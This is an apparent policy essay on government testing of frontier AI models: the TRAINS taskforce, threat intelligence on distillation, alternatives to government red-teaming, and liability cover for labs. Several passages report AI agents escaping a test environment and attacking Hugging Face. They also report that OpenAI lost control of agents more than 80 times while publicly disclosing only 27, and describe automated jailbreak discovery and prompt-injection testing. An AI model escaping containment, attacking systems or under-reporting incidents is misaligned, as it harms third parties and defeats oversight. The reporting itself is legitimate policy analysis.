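NNSA covers one subject, while the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce brings together agencies that cover many. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it began in November 2024, chaired by the institute that is now CAISI. Its first members were the NSA and other parts of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and its agency CISA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May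 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

The taskforce's member agencies contribute specialists, technical infrastructure and other resources. They develop tests, red-team models and assess national security risks in fields including radiological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. An agreement with CAISI may give a lab access to experts from all these agencies without having to negotiate with each one. NIST describes the taskforce's purpose but gives no example of a finding that the taskforce has passed to a lab.

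After a secret test, the lab needs the results in a form its engineers can use, but classification makes this difficult. In the United States, a person generally needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to see classified information, and has to read the most sensitive material in an approved facility. Clearances go almost entirely to citizens, and labs employ many people from other countries. Some of the engineers who know a safeguard best may therefore never be eligible to read a report about its weaknesses.

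An agency could tell the lab only its verdict, for instance that a model crosses the classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409. The lab would know that it should take more care, but not which ability put the model over it. The agency could instead brief a few employees with clearances. They would understand the problem, but might have to ask colleagues for a particular change without being able to explain why. NNSA solved this by turning secret knowledge into a list that Anthropic's team could work from. But the partners spent a year red-teaming before they began on the classifier, and a process that long is awkward for a lab that plans to release its next model within weeks.

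NIST's description of the taskforce does not cover clearances for lab staff or where they would read results. Under the June order, officials are to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that the national cyber director has told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to find out what labs receive.

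### Threat intelligence

Red-teaming shows a lab how someone could attack it, while threat intelligence covers who is actually attacking or misusing its systems, and how. A lab would especially want to hear about state-backed hackers, attempts to steal a model's weights, and customers who use a model to do harm. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications and recruit sources, so they may know things about these threats that no private tester could discover.

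Governments have promised much of this. CAISI's May 2026 agreements provide for information-sharing. In September 2025, NIST wrote that CAISI had spent a year helping American developers guard against security risks, including malicious cyber actors. NIST's example was CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on flaws in the companies' own systems, and it mentioned no warning about a particular attacker.

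The best documented exchange concerns distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. It is a normal research technique, but a competitor can also use it to copy many of a model's abilities without stealing the weights.

The labs were the first to raise the alarm about model theft. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims, according to Lawfare. Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. By April the three companies were working together against model theft, according to *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026).

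That month the White House told agencies in a memo that the administration would share more information with companies about large-scale distillation attempts (Defense One, 2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists better coordination among companies as another aim.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave labs substantial information in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They listed the American models each had targeted and often the abilities it sought. For example, they said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also described "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests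 come from.

A lab can see suspicious traffic on its own service, but it can't see what the same customer is doing to other labs, and it may struggle to tell who is behind an intermediary's accounts. The advisory helps with both problems and gives the agencies' view that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Beijing's role as tacit encouragement, not direction.

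Some of this was already known. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that Anthropic had publicly accused Alibaba months earlier. The agencies' summary doesn't separate what they discovered themselves from what the labs had told them, so the labs may have been getting some of their own information back.

The accompanying advice was mixed. The agencies recommended watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price. A large lab may well do this already. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

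The advisory is also hard to count as something labs get in return for early access. The agencies published it, so a lab that had never given government testers access to its models could read it on the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Warnings about hackers and stolen weights are harder to trace. An agency that spotted a foreign intelligence service inside a lab's network would probably warn the lab privately, and neither would be eager to publicise the incident, so a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that no warnings were given. But a lab that wants to know what it will get for cooperating must rely mostly on promises, because there are few documented cases of labs receiving such help.

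What labs send to governments is easier to see than what they learn in return. On 30 June 2026, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, show them its threat intelligence reports before publication, and join the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also offered to have staff work alongside government evaluators and to set aside computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic announced no matching government commitment to share intelligence with it.

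Labs see the accounts and the requests, so they may notice misuse before any agency does. Google Cloud, for example, publishes Google's findings on how groups from North Korea and Iran use AI to deceive people online, and on attempts to extract models. An agency might tell the lab who is paying the people behind an account, or what else they are planning. Judging by the published evidence, governments may get more from this exchange than labs do.

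### Could a lab get the same help elsewhere?

Labs can run bug bounty programmes, which reward anyone who reports a flaw. According to Anthropic's 2025 account, these bring in many reports from a wide range of people, but specialist teams such as government testers are better at finding complex and subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge. Anthropic uses both. After the trouble over Fable 5, it opened a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks.

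But the comparison favors the government testers, because they had unprotected models, design documents and live classifier scores, while a bounty hunter usually works from outside with none of these. OpenAI acknowledges that similar access helped UK AISI find flaws that would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. To learn what the government testers added, a lab would have to give a good private team the same access for the same time and compare the results. Neither company's 2025 account includes such a trial.

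Labs also give private testers serious work. OpenAI had Irregular, a commercial security lab, test Astra's hacking abilities. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. It broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws, but failed against fully hardened targets. It also completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, up from six. These results are similar to what a government tester provides in an unclassified cyber evaluation. OpenAI used another company, Gray Swan, to test Astra's resistance to prompt injection.

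Labs can get scientific expertise from non-profits, so they don't need a government to find out that a model knows a lot of virology. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, provided 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, written and reviewed by PhD-level virologists. Astra answered 56% of them completely correctly, while the experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22%. Anthropic also planned to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of its own July incidents.

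AI models are also taking over some of the attacking. In 2025 Anthropic singled out automated attacks as a contribution from government testers, but OpenAI now runs its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to strengthen the safeguards for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On one of OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%.

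Astra can also look for ordinary software flaws. It built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, with experts supervising but giving it no ideas, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A lab that can use such a model to test its own products has less need of outsiders to find vulnerabilities like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It may still want outsiders who approach the problem differently, since a lab's staff and its models can overlook the same flaws.

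For ordinary red-teaming, a government tester is one good option among several, and its advantage is probably shrinking. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the launch on 1 September 2026 is consistent with this. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, also reports that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access. One government's testers may have been able to substitute for another's. Ticong points out that UK AISI could still find problems in a later review, but by then Anthropic would have lost the chance to change the safeguards before launch.

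Anthropic evidently thought it could manage without UK AISI's help on that version. Kelly reported a second refusal later that month, but that refusal is weaker evidence of how much the company valued the testing, because by then the White House had asked labs to hold their models back.

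## Can testing protect a lab from lawsuits and state laws?

Unlike testers a lab hires itself, a government can change the lab's liability if its model hurts someone. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that labs that worked voluntarily with the federal government should get protection from liability and from state AI laws. Congress has not agreed to this proposal, although a bill before the House would override several of the state laws for every lab.

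Liability cover is any legal rule that reduces what a lab may owe, or be penalised for, because it cooperated with testing. There are five main kinds, and some are far worse for accident victims than others.

### Five kinds of cover

Confidentiality is the mildest form of legal protection. The government agrees to keep what a lab submits from competitors and the public, and sometimes agrees not to use it against the lab. The lab's liability to people it harms stays the same, but those people may find it harder to prove their case.

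The closest American precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a software vulnerability or of an attacker's methods. When a company gives the government an indicator, the public can't get it through a freedom-of-information request, and federal and state agencies generally can't use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. The Act also bars lawsuits against the company for sharing the indicator.

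The Act would be of limited use to a lab. A technique for defeating a model's cyber safeguards might count as an indicator, but a finding that the model gives good advice on growing viruses would not. The bar on lawsuits generally applies only to information that reaches the government through a Homeland Security channel, so a report that a lab emailed to CAISI would probably fall outside it. The Act also protects only the sharing of information, so if a lab reports a vulnerability but leaves it open and a criminal exploits it, the victims can still sue.

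Labs can't depend on the Act either. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and by June 2026 Congress had renewed it only for months at a time. A House draft bill from that month would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

A safe harbour, or legal defence, lets a lab win some or all of a lawsuit if it proves it took certain steps, such as submitting its model for testing. A complete safe harbour then ends the victim's claim. Under a weaker rule, courts presume the lab was careful unless the victim proves otherwise.

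Congress passed the SAFETY Act of 2002 after the September 11 attacks, when makers of security equipment feared that lawsuits over a single attack could ruin them. If the Department of Homeland Security certifies a product under the act, courts presume that the seller has a defence normally reserved for government contractors. A victim can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department.

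The same Act also caps damages for sellers that receive a lower level of approval, called designation. The department decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry to pay victims, and the seller can't owe more than that for an attack. Both protections apply only after the secretary of homeland security determines that an act of terrorism has occurred, so they would not help a lab whose agents broke into another company by mistake.

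Under pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. States impose duties on companies through statutes and through common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, which include the general duty to take reasonable care. Congress can pre-empt either or both.

Whether federal approval of a product protects its maker depends heavily on what Congress wrote. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Riegels sued after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding review, which took about 1,200 hours per device on average, and Congress had barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices. The Supreme Court held that a jury's finding of negligence would amount to a state requirement,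 so the Riegels lost. Twelve years earlier, the court had let a similar claim go ahead against the maker of a device that had passed only a review averaging 20 hours.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite result. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with one of Wyeth's drugs. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Levine kept her award because Congress had written no equivalent bar for prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency.

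A lab whose model CAISI has tested is much more like Wyeth. No federal statute stops states from adding requirements, CAISI does not approve the models it tests, and the lab can strengthen its safeguards whenever it likes. Labs may welcome Executive Order 14409's bar on mandatory licensing, but it leaves them without a federal approval to show a court.

Under government indemnity, victims sue as usual and taxpayers pay some or all of what the company owes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for nuclear power. Private insurers would cover a reactor accident only up to $60 million, so the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress also capped the industry's total liability at the combined $560 million. OpenAI's proposals on testing do not mention indemnity.

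### What OpenAI has asked for

In a letter to the White House science office on 13 March 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed that companies work voluntarily with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute (Lehane, 2025). Testing could take place on secure federal premises. In return, the government would give companies "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane contrasted this plan with the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

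In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than a federal review.

The word "including" suggests that OpenAI wanted more than pre-emption, but Lehane didn't say whether the additional protection would be a defence, a cap or something else. A company would have earned the protection by participating, whatever the testers found. California's rules would still have bound any lab that hadn't signed up with the federal government.

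OpenAI concedes in a footnote to the letter that pre-emption "will require an act of Congress". So the agency that would receive the models had no power to grant the main thing OpenAI wanted in return.

In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, with a much broader safe harbour. A developer that had published safety reports would have been liable for a disaster on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage only if it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Carelessness alone would not have made it liable. The bill did not require a government test, so a developer could have qualified using its own reports.

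By June OpenAI's stated position was quite different. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal law, proposed that liability rules preserve accountability for severe harms and not provide "blanket safe harbors". Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, and these evaluations would become mandatory once the agency had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

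The blueprint still proposes that Congress pre-empt state laws on the same safety risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Pre-emption would no longer be a reward for labs that volunteer for testing. Every lab would benefit from it, and testing would be mandatory for the largest.

The word "blanket" leaves OpenAI room to support narrower protection. Khan (2026) calls the blueprint's liability clause "a stance rather than a standard" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. To make the clause work, Congress would have to decide how careful a lab must be, who may sue, and whether following the federal rules wins the case or only counts as evidence of care. Khan also objects that the blueprint ties accountability to how severe the harm is, while liability law usually looks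 at how the company behaved. Under the blueprint's approach, a careless lab might owe nothing to the victims of serious but not catastrophic harm.

Khan worries more about timing. Congress can end a state law as soon as it passes a bill, but CAISI would need years to develop the evaluation methods meant to replace it. If pre-emption came first, California's SB 53, which already carries penalties, would be gone before the federal system could function. OpenAI's condition that the framework be "in place" would help only if Congress defined that phrase to mean working methods and trained staff, not just a statute. Khan also expects years of litigation over which state laws address "the same frontier safety risks".

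In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for a system that prevents harm instead of relying primarily on accountability afterwards. Prevention is clearly better where it works, since paying damages cannot undo a pandemic. But under OpenAI's own plan, a lab could release a model against CAISI's advice, and liability would then be one of the few remaining deterrents.

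Khan reports that eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stricter regime in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. That would put labs closer to Medtronic's position. If Congress paired real approval with an express bar on state requirements, labs could argue that a jury should not second-guess the tester. Labs would give up much more control in return for that protection.

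### What lawmakers have offered

On 4 June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that was already contentious, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

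The pre-emption was narrower than that description suggests. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it covered laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It left in place laws that apply to businesses generally, rules about how people use AI, and common-law remedies. For example, California could not have told a lab how to write its safety plan, but a Californian injured by a model could still have sued.

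The group introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It grew out of the June draft, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. The section has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the section's targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

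Section 9 preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include the ordinary duty to take care. But it also bars any state "requirement" on certain subjects, and *Riegel* established that a jury verdict can be a requirement. The first of those subjects is what a developer tells the public about a model's risks, so a lab might argue that the section bars a victim from suing it for failing to warn her. The victim would probably win that argument, but the June draft would have avoided it by expressly preserving common-law remedies.

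In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the revisions but still objected to the pre-emption clause.

The bill grants one broad immunity, which protects the testers rather than the labs. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed private verifier. If a catastrophe followed, nobody could sue the verifier except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had met its obligations under the Act could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, verifiers might refuse the work, since one disaster could cost them far more than they would ever earn in fees. But lawsuits would then do little to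 deter carelessness, so the government would have to deter it by threatening to revoke verifiers' licences.

The testing itself gives the lab less protection. Assessment reports that reach the Commerce Department would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but people harmed by the lab could still sue it, and it could still be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

Labs would also gain some protection from the federal government. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but this procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. A lab could ask a court to stop an order that bypassed it. After the sudden export controls of June 2026, a lab might value this protection as much as pre-emption, but it would not have to volunteer for any tests to get it.

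An amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give companies a defence if they coordinate on AI security risks, for example by jointly delaying or limiting a system, and first notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The defence would not cover a company's dealings with a government tester. A proposal from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would require evaluation, impose liability on developers and limit liability waivers.

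State legislators have come closer to the exchange that OpenAI first described. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year.

No enacted American law protects a lab from liability in return for letting a government test its model. Texas comes closest with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, has a defence if the state attorney general sues under the Act. Any competent tester can do the testing, including the company's own staff. The defence doesn't apply to a victim's lawsuit. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists no action after the federal bill's referral to two House committees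 on 23 July.

The White House can't easily pre-empt state AI laws on its own. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but the department needs a legal ground to win. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed each federal attempt at pre-emption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is slightly too strong, because Congress can give an agency the power to override state law. But OpenAI also looked to Congress in its footnote, so both sides agree that Congress would have to act.

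### What a cap does to a lab's spending

Suppose a lab's model has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm, and the lab would have to pay for all of it. The lab's expected cost is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year would halve the chance of harm and cut that expected cost by $50 million, so the lab buys it.

If Congress now caps damages at $500 million, the lab's expected cost falls to $10 million. The same safeguard then saves the lab only $5 million, so the lab no longer has a financial reason to spend $40 million on it, even though the danger to everyone else hasn't changed. In this example, any cap below $4 billion has that effect.

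Congress could instead grant the cap only to labs that buy the safeguard. The lab would pay $40 million for the safeguard plus $5 million in expected damages, or $45 million in all. Without the safeguard, it would lose the cap and face the full $100 million in expected damages, so it buys the safeguard. The model is as safe as it was under full liability, but victims now bear all damages above $500 million, an expected $45 million a year.

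A conditional cap works only if someone can tell a good safeguard from a bad one. If a lab could satisfy the tester with a $5 million safeguard that looked impressive but did nothing, the lab would pay $15 million a year instead of $45 million, and the public would still face the original 2% risk.

| Rule | Chance of harm | Lab's expected yearly cost | Victims' unpaid expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
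| Full liability | 1% | $90 million | None | $90 million |
| Cap for every lab | 2% | $10 million | $90 million | $100 million |
| Cap only with the real safeguard | 1% | $45 million | $45 million | $90 million |
| Cap with a useless safeguard | 2% | $15 million | $90 million | $105 million |

If the government indemnified the lab instead of capping its liability, taxpayers would pay the amounts in the fourth column. Victims would be better off than under a cap, but the lab's incentives would be the same.

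The example leaves out the customers that a disaster would drive away. If the lab expected to lose more than $3.5 billion that way, it would buy the safeguard even with a cap for everyone. But full liability also works less well in practice than in the table. Victims may be unable to prove that a particular model caused their loss, and a lab that expected to pay for less than 80% of the harm would not buy the safeguard even without a cap. A smaller lab might also go bankrupt long before paying $5 billion, which limits its liability even if Congress sets no cap.

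### Can a tester's findings reach a court?

Two government inquiries in 2026 have made the records that testing creates a more pressing worry for labs.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena, a formal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models that it knew to be dangerous.

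OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman responded that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports about it (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

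The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. The other demands are a greater threat to OpenAI. They include court orders on how it operates and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

California's suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that interferes with public rights. Both apply to businesses generally, so the FRONTIER Act would probably not have stopped the suit. The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI likewise relies on the state's general consumer law and common law. The bill would have more effect on disputes such as the one Fortune (2026) covered in February, in which a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI's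 release of GPT-5.3-Codex had breached California's AI safety law. OpenAI disputed the allegation.

The second inquiry is federal. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

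Neither California nor the FTC is known to have obtained a CAISI or UK AISI report. But an enforcer could easily subpoena one from the lab, which usually has a copy. CAISI's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind the lab's opponents. A judge can order those opponents to keep the lab's trade secrets private, but they still get to read them.

Labs can't keep test records out of court just by involving lawyers. Legal advice is privileged, but sending a technical report to a lawyer doesn't make it legal advice. Most federal courts also hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government gives up the privilege against everyone else. Records preserved for one case may also be useful in another. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep every record of the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

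Getting a report from the government is harder. Federal agencies can withhold confidential business information and classified material from the public, and a state court generally cannot force a federal employee to testify. However, another federal agency could ask for the report. The June 2026 order calls for confidentiality but does not forbid officials to use a test result in an enforcement case, whereas the 2015 Act largely forbids such use of threat indicators. CAISI's unpublished agreements may have stricter terms.

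Anyone can use a published finding, including a state that is suing the lab. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The same figures appear in California's complaint, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). California may have got them from OpenAI rather than METR, but it didn't need a subpoena to learn them because METR had published them.

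### Should cooperation buy protection?

The best argument for legal protection is that it makes labs more candid. Testers do their best work when a lab tells them which weaknesses it already suspects, and a lab that expects its answers to be used in a lawsuit will describe fewer of them. It might also ask for a spoken briefing instead of a written report, or avoid tests that could produce bad results.

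OpenAI's dealings with California offer some support for this. The state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and heavily redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, this is how a lab behaves when it knows an enforcer is reading, and a tester without subpoena power would get even less. But the case also shows the harm secrecy can do. The public knew about 27 losses of control until a state investigation revealed that there had been more than 80.

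Labs also want legal certainty. Lehane argues that a patchwork of state laws would confuse consumers and divert engineers from safety work, especially at small companies. The burden is real, but he also describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as largely aligned, which makes pre-emption less urgent. Congress could also give labs certainty without lowering their liability by writing one clear national standard of care and leaving victims free to sue under it.

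The argument that legal protection makes labs more candid with testers supports confidentiality and a limited bar on using test reports as evidence, similar to the limited immunity that aviation regulators give people who report their own mistakes. It doesn't support a cap on damages, which would protect a lab even if it had told the tester nothing useful. A lab that fears its test report will be used against it needs protection for that report, and victims could still prove their case from server logs, witnesses and the model's behaviour.

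If a lab's legal protection depends on a test, the test also has to meet a high standard. A report as tentative as the one on OpenAI's o1 would be a poor basis for telling an injured person that the lab had done enough. And if a favourable report were worth tens of millions of dollars a year to the lab, as in the example above, the lab would have a strong reason to push for one.

If a lab pays less in damages, someone else bears more of the loss. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, for example, the hospital's owner would not have agreed to the exchange between the lab and the tester, and would have gained nothing from it unless the testing made the attack less likely. If governments think access to models is worth paying for, indemnifying labs would at least put the cost on the taxpayers the testers work for, and record it in the public accounts, where voters could object to it.

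## What commercial and political advantages come with cooperation?

Cooperation may bring a lab customers, influence over the rules or better treatment from officials, but no lab has won legal protection by letting a government test its models. Public evidence ties two advantages directly to cooperation. Executive Order 14409 offers participating labs a say in who gets a new model first, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after the company made a set of promises. The link between cooperation and the other advantages is mostly inference.

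### Choosing who gets the model first

Under the order's voluntary framework, a lab can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", who get a covered model before everyone else. The purpose stated in the Federal Register is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank that gets a model with strong hacking skills a few weeks early can fix holes in its own software before criminals have the same tool. The lab gets an important customer with an urgent reason to start using its product.

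Another part of the order could bring labs more customers. It directs CISA to help government agencies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order leaves open who would pay.

Labs could already choose their early customers, though. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic first offered Mythos to a group it selected itself. The clause gives labs a share in a decision they used to make alone and, according to the law-firm note on Mondaq, gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access. This benefits labs only if officials would otherwise choose the partners themselves or delay the release.

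On 26 June, before the framework existed, the government was involved in two such releases. OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government approved their participation, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. The difference matters because a lab that only informs officials still controls the release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) also describes case-by-case approval, under unclear criteria.

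The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Bove says these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that trusted-partner status has no public criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. It recommends that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Without public criteria, a bank whose competitor got a model a month earlier could not find out why. A lab could favour its best clients, or officials could favour their friends, without having to explain the choice. There is no public evidence that either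 has happened.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the list of partners either. There is a reasonable case for keeping the names secret, since a list of organisations holding a powerful hacking tool would show thieves where to look, but this does not justify keeping the criteria secret.

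### Selling to the government

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed making safety evaluation a condition of federal use. Agencies would ban frontier AI from government-owned systems unless it had undergone "a recognized safety evaluation", and would stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for "sensitive government contexts". This is looser than a requirement to go through CAISI, because OpenAI does not define "recognized" or name CAISI in the clause. In a separate proposal in the same document, OpenAI calls for mandatory CAISI testing before release.

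CAISI would probably still heavily influence which evaluations counted, because OpenAI also wants it to set standards for private assessors and certify them. A lab that CAISI had already tested would be ready to bid, while a newcomer would first have to find an evaluator. Khan points out that the purchasing rule relies on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

Federal sales alone give the biggest labs little incentive to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) found a $200 million award to Anthropic from the Defense Department and one of $18,960 from the State Department. By April 2026, the company's annualized revenue was more than $30 billion, so the two awards together were less than 1% of that. These figures suggest that Anthropic does not rely heavily on federal contracts, contrary to what Bove writes. However, contractors matter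 too, because the government can press them to drop a supplier.

Anthropic's experience shows that a testing record does little to protect a lab's federal business. The company had worked with CAISI since August 2024. On 27 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

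The government seems to have kept testing Anthropic's model even while refusing to buy from the company. In April, Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report, which Reuters could not confirm, that CAISI was testing how well Mythos could hack. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was also using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the government's interest in assessing Mythos "independent" of the department's move away from Claude, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports. He also said the Pentagon would not take Anthropic on as a vendor, according to MeriTalk.

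### Can a test pass for an endorsement?

Labs cite government tests when they release a model, and a careless reader could mistake the citation for government approval. The risk depends on how much the lab tells readers about the tests. Few people would see an endorsement in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports unwelcome results from UK AISI and states that the institute ran out of time to finish one set of tests.

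When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it cited CAISI's agreement that the model's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so readers cannot easily find out how long the researchers spent on testing, what they tried or what reservations they had. The statement also covers only the safeguards, but a customer could easily think the government had found the whole product safe.

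News coverage can strengthen that impression. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House had "cleared" GPT-5.6 for launch after technical testing. To a casual reader, "cleared" suggests the mandatory "preclearance" that the June order disclaims.

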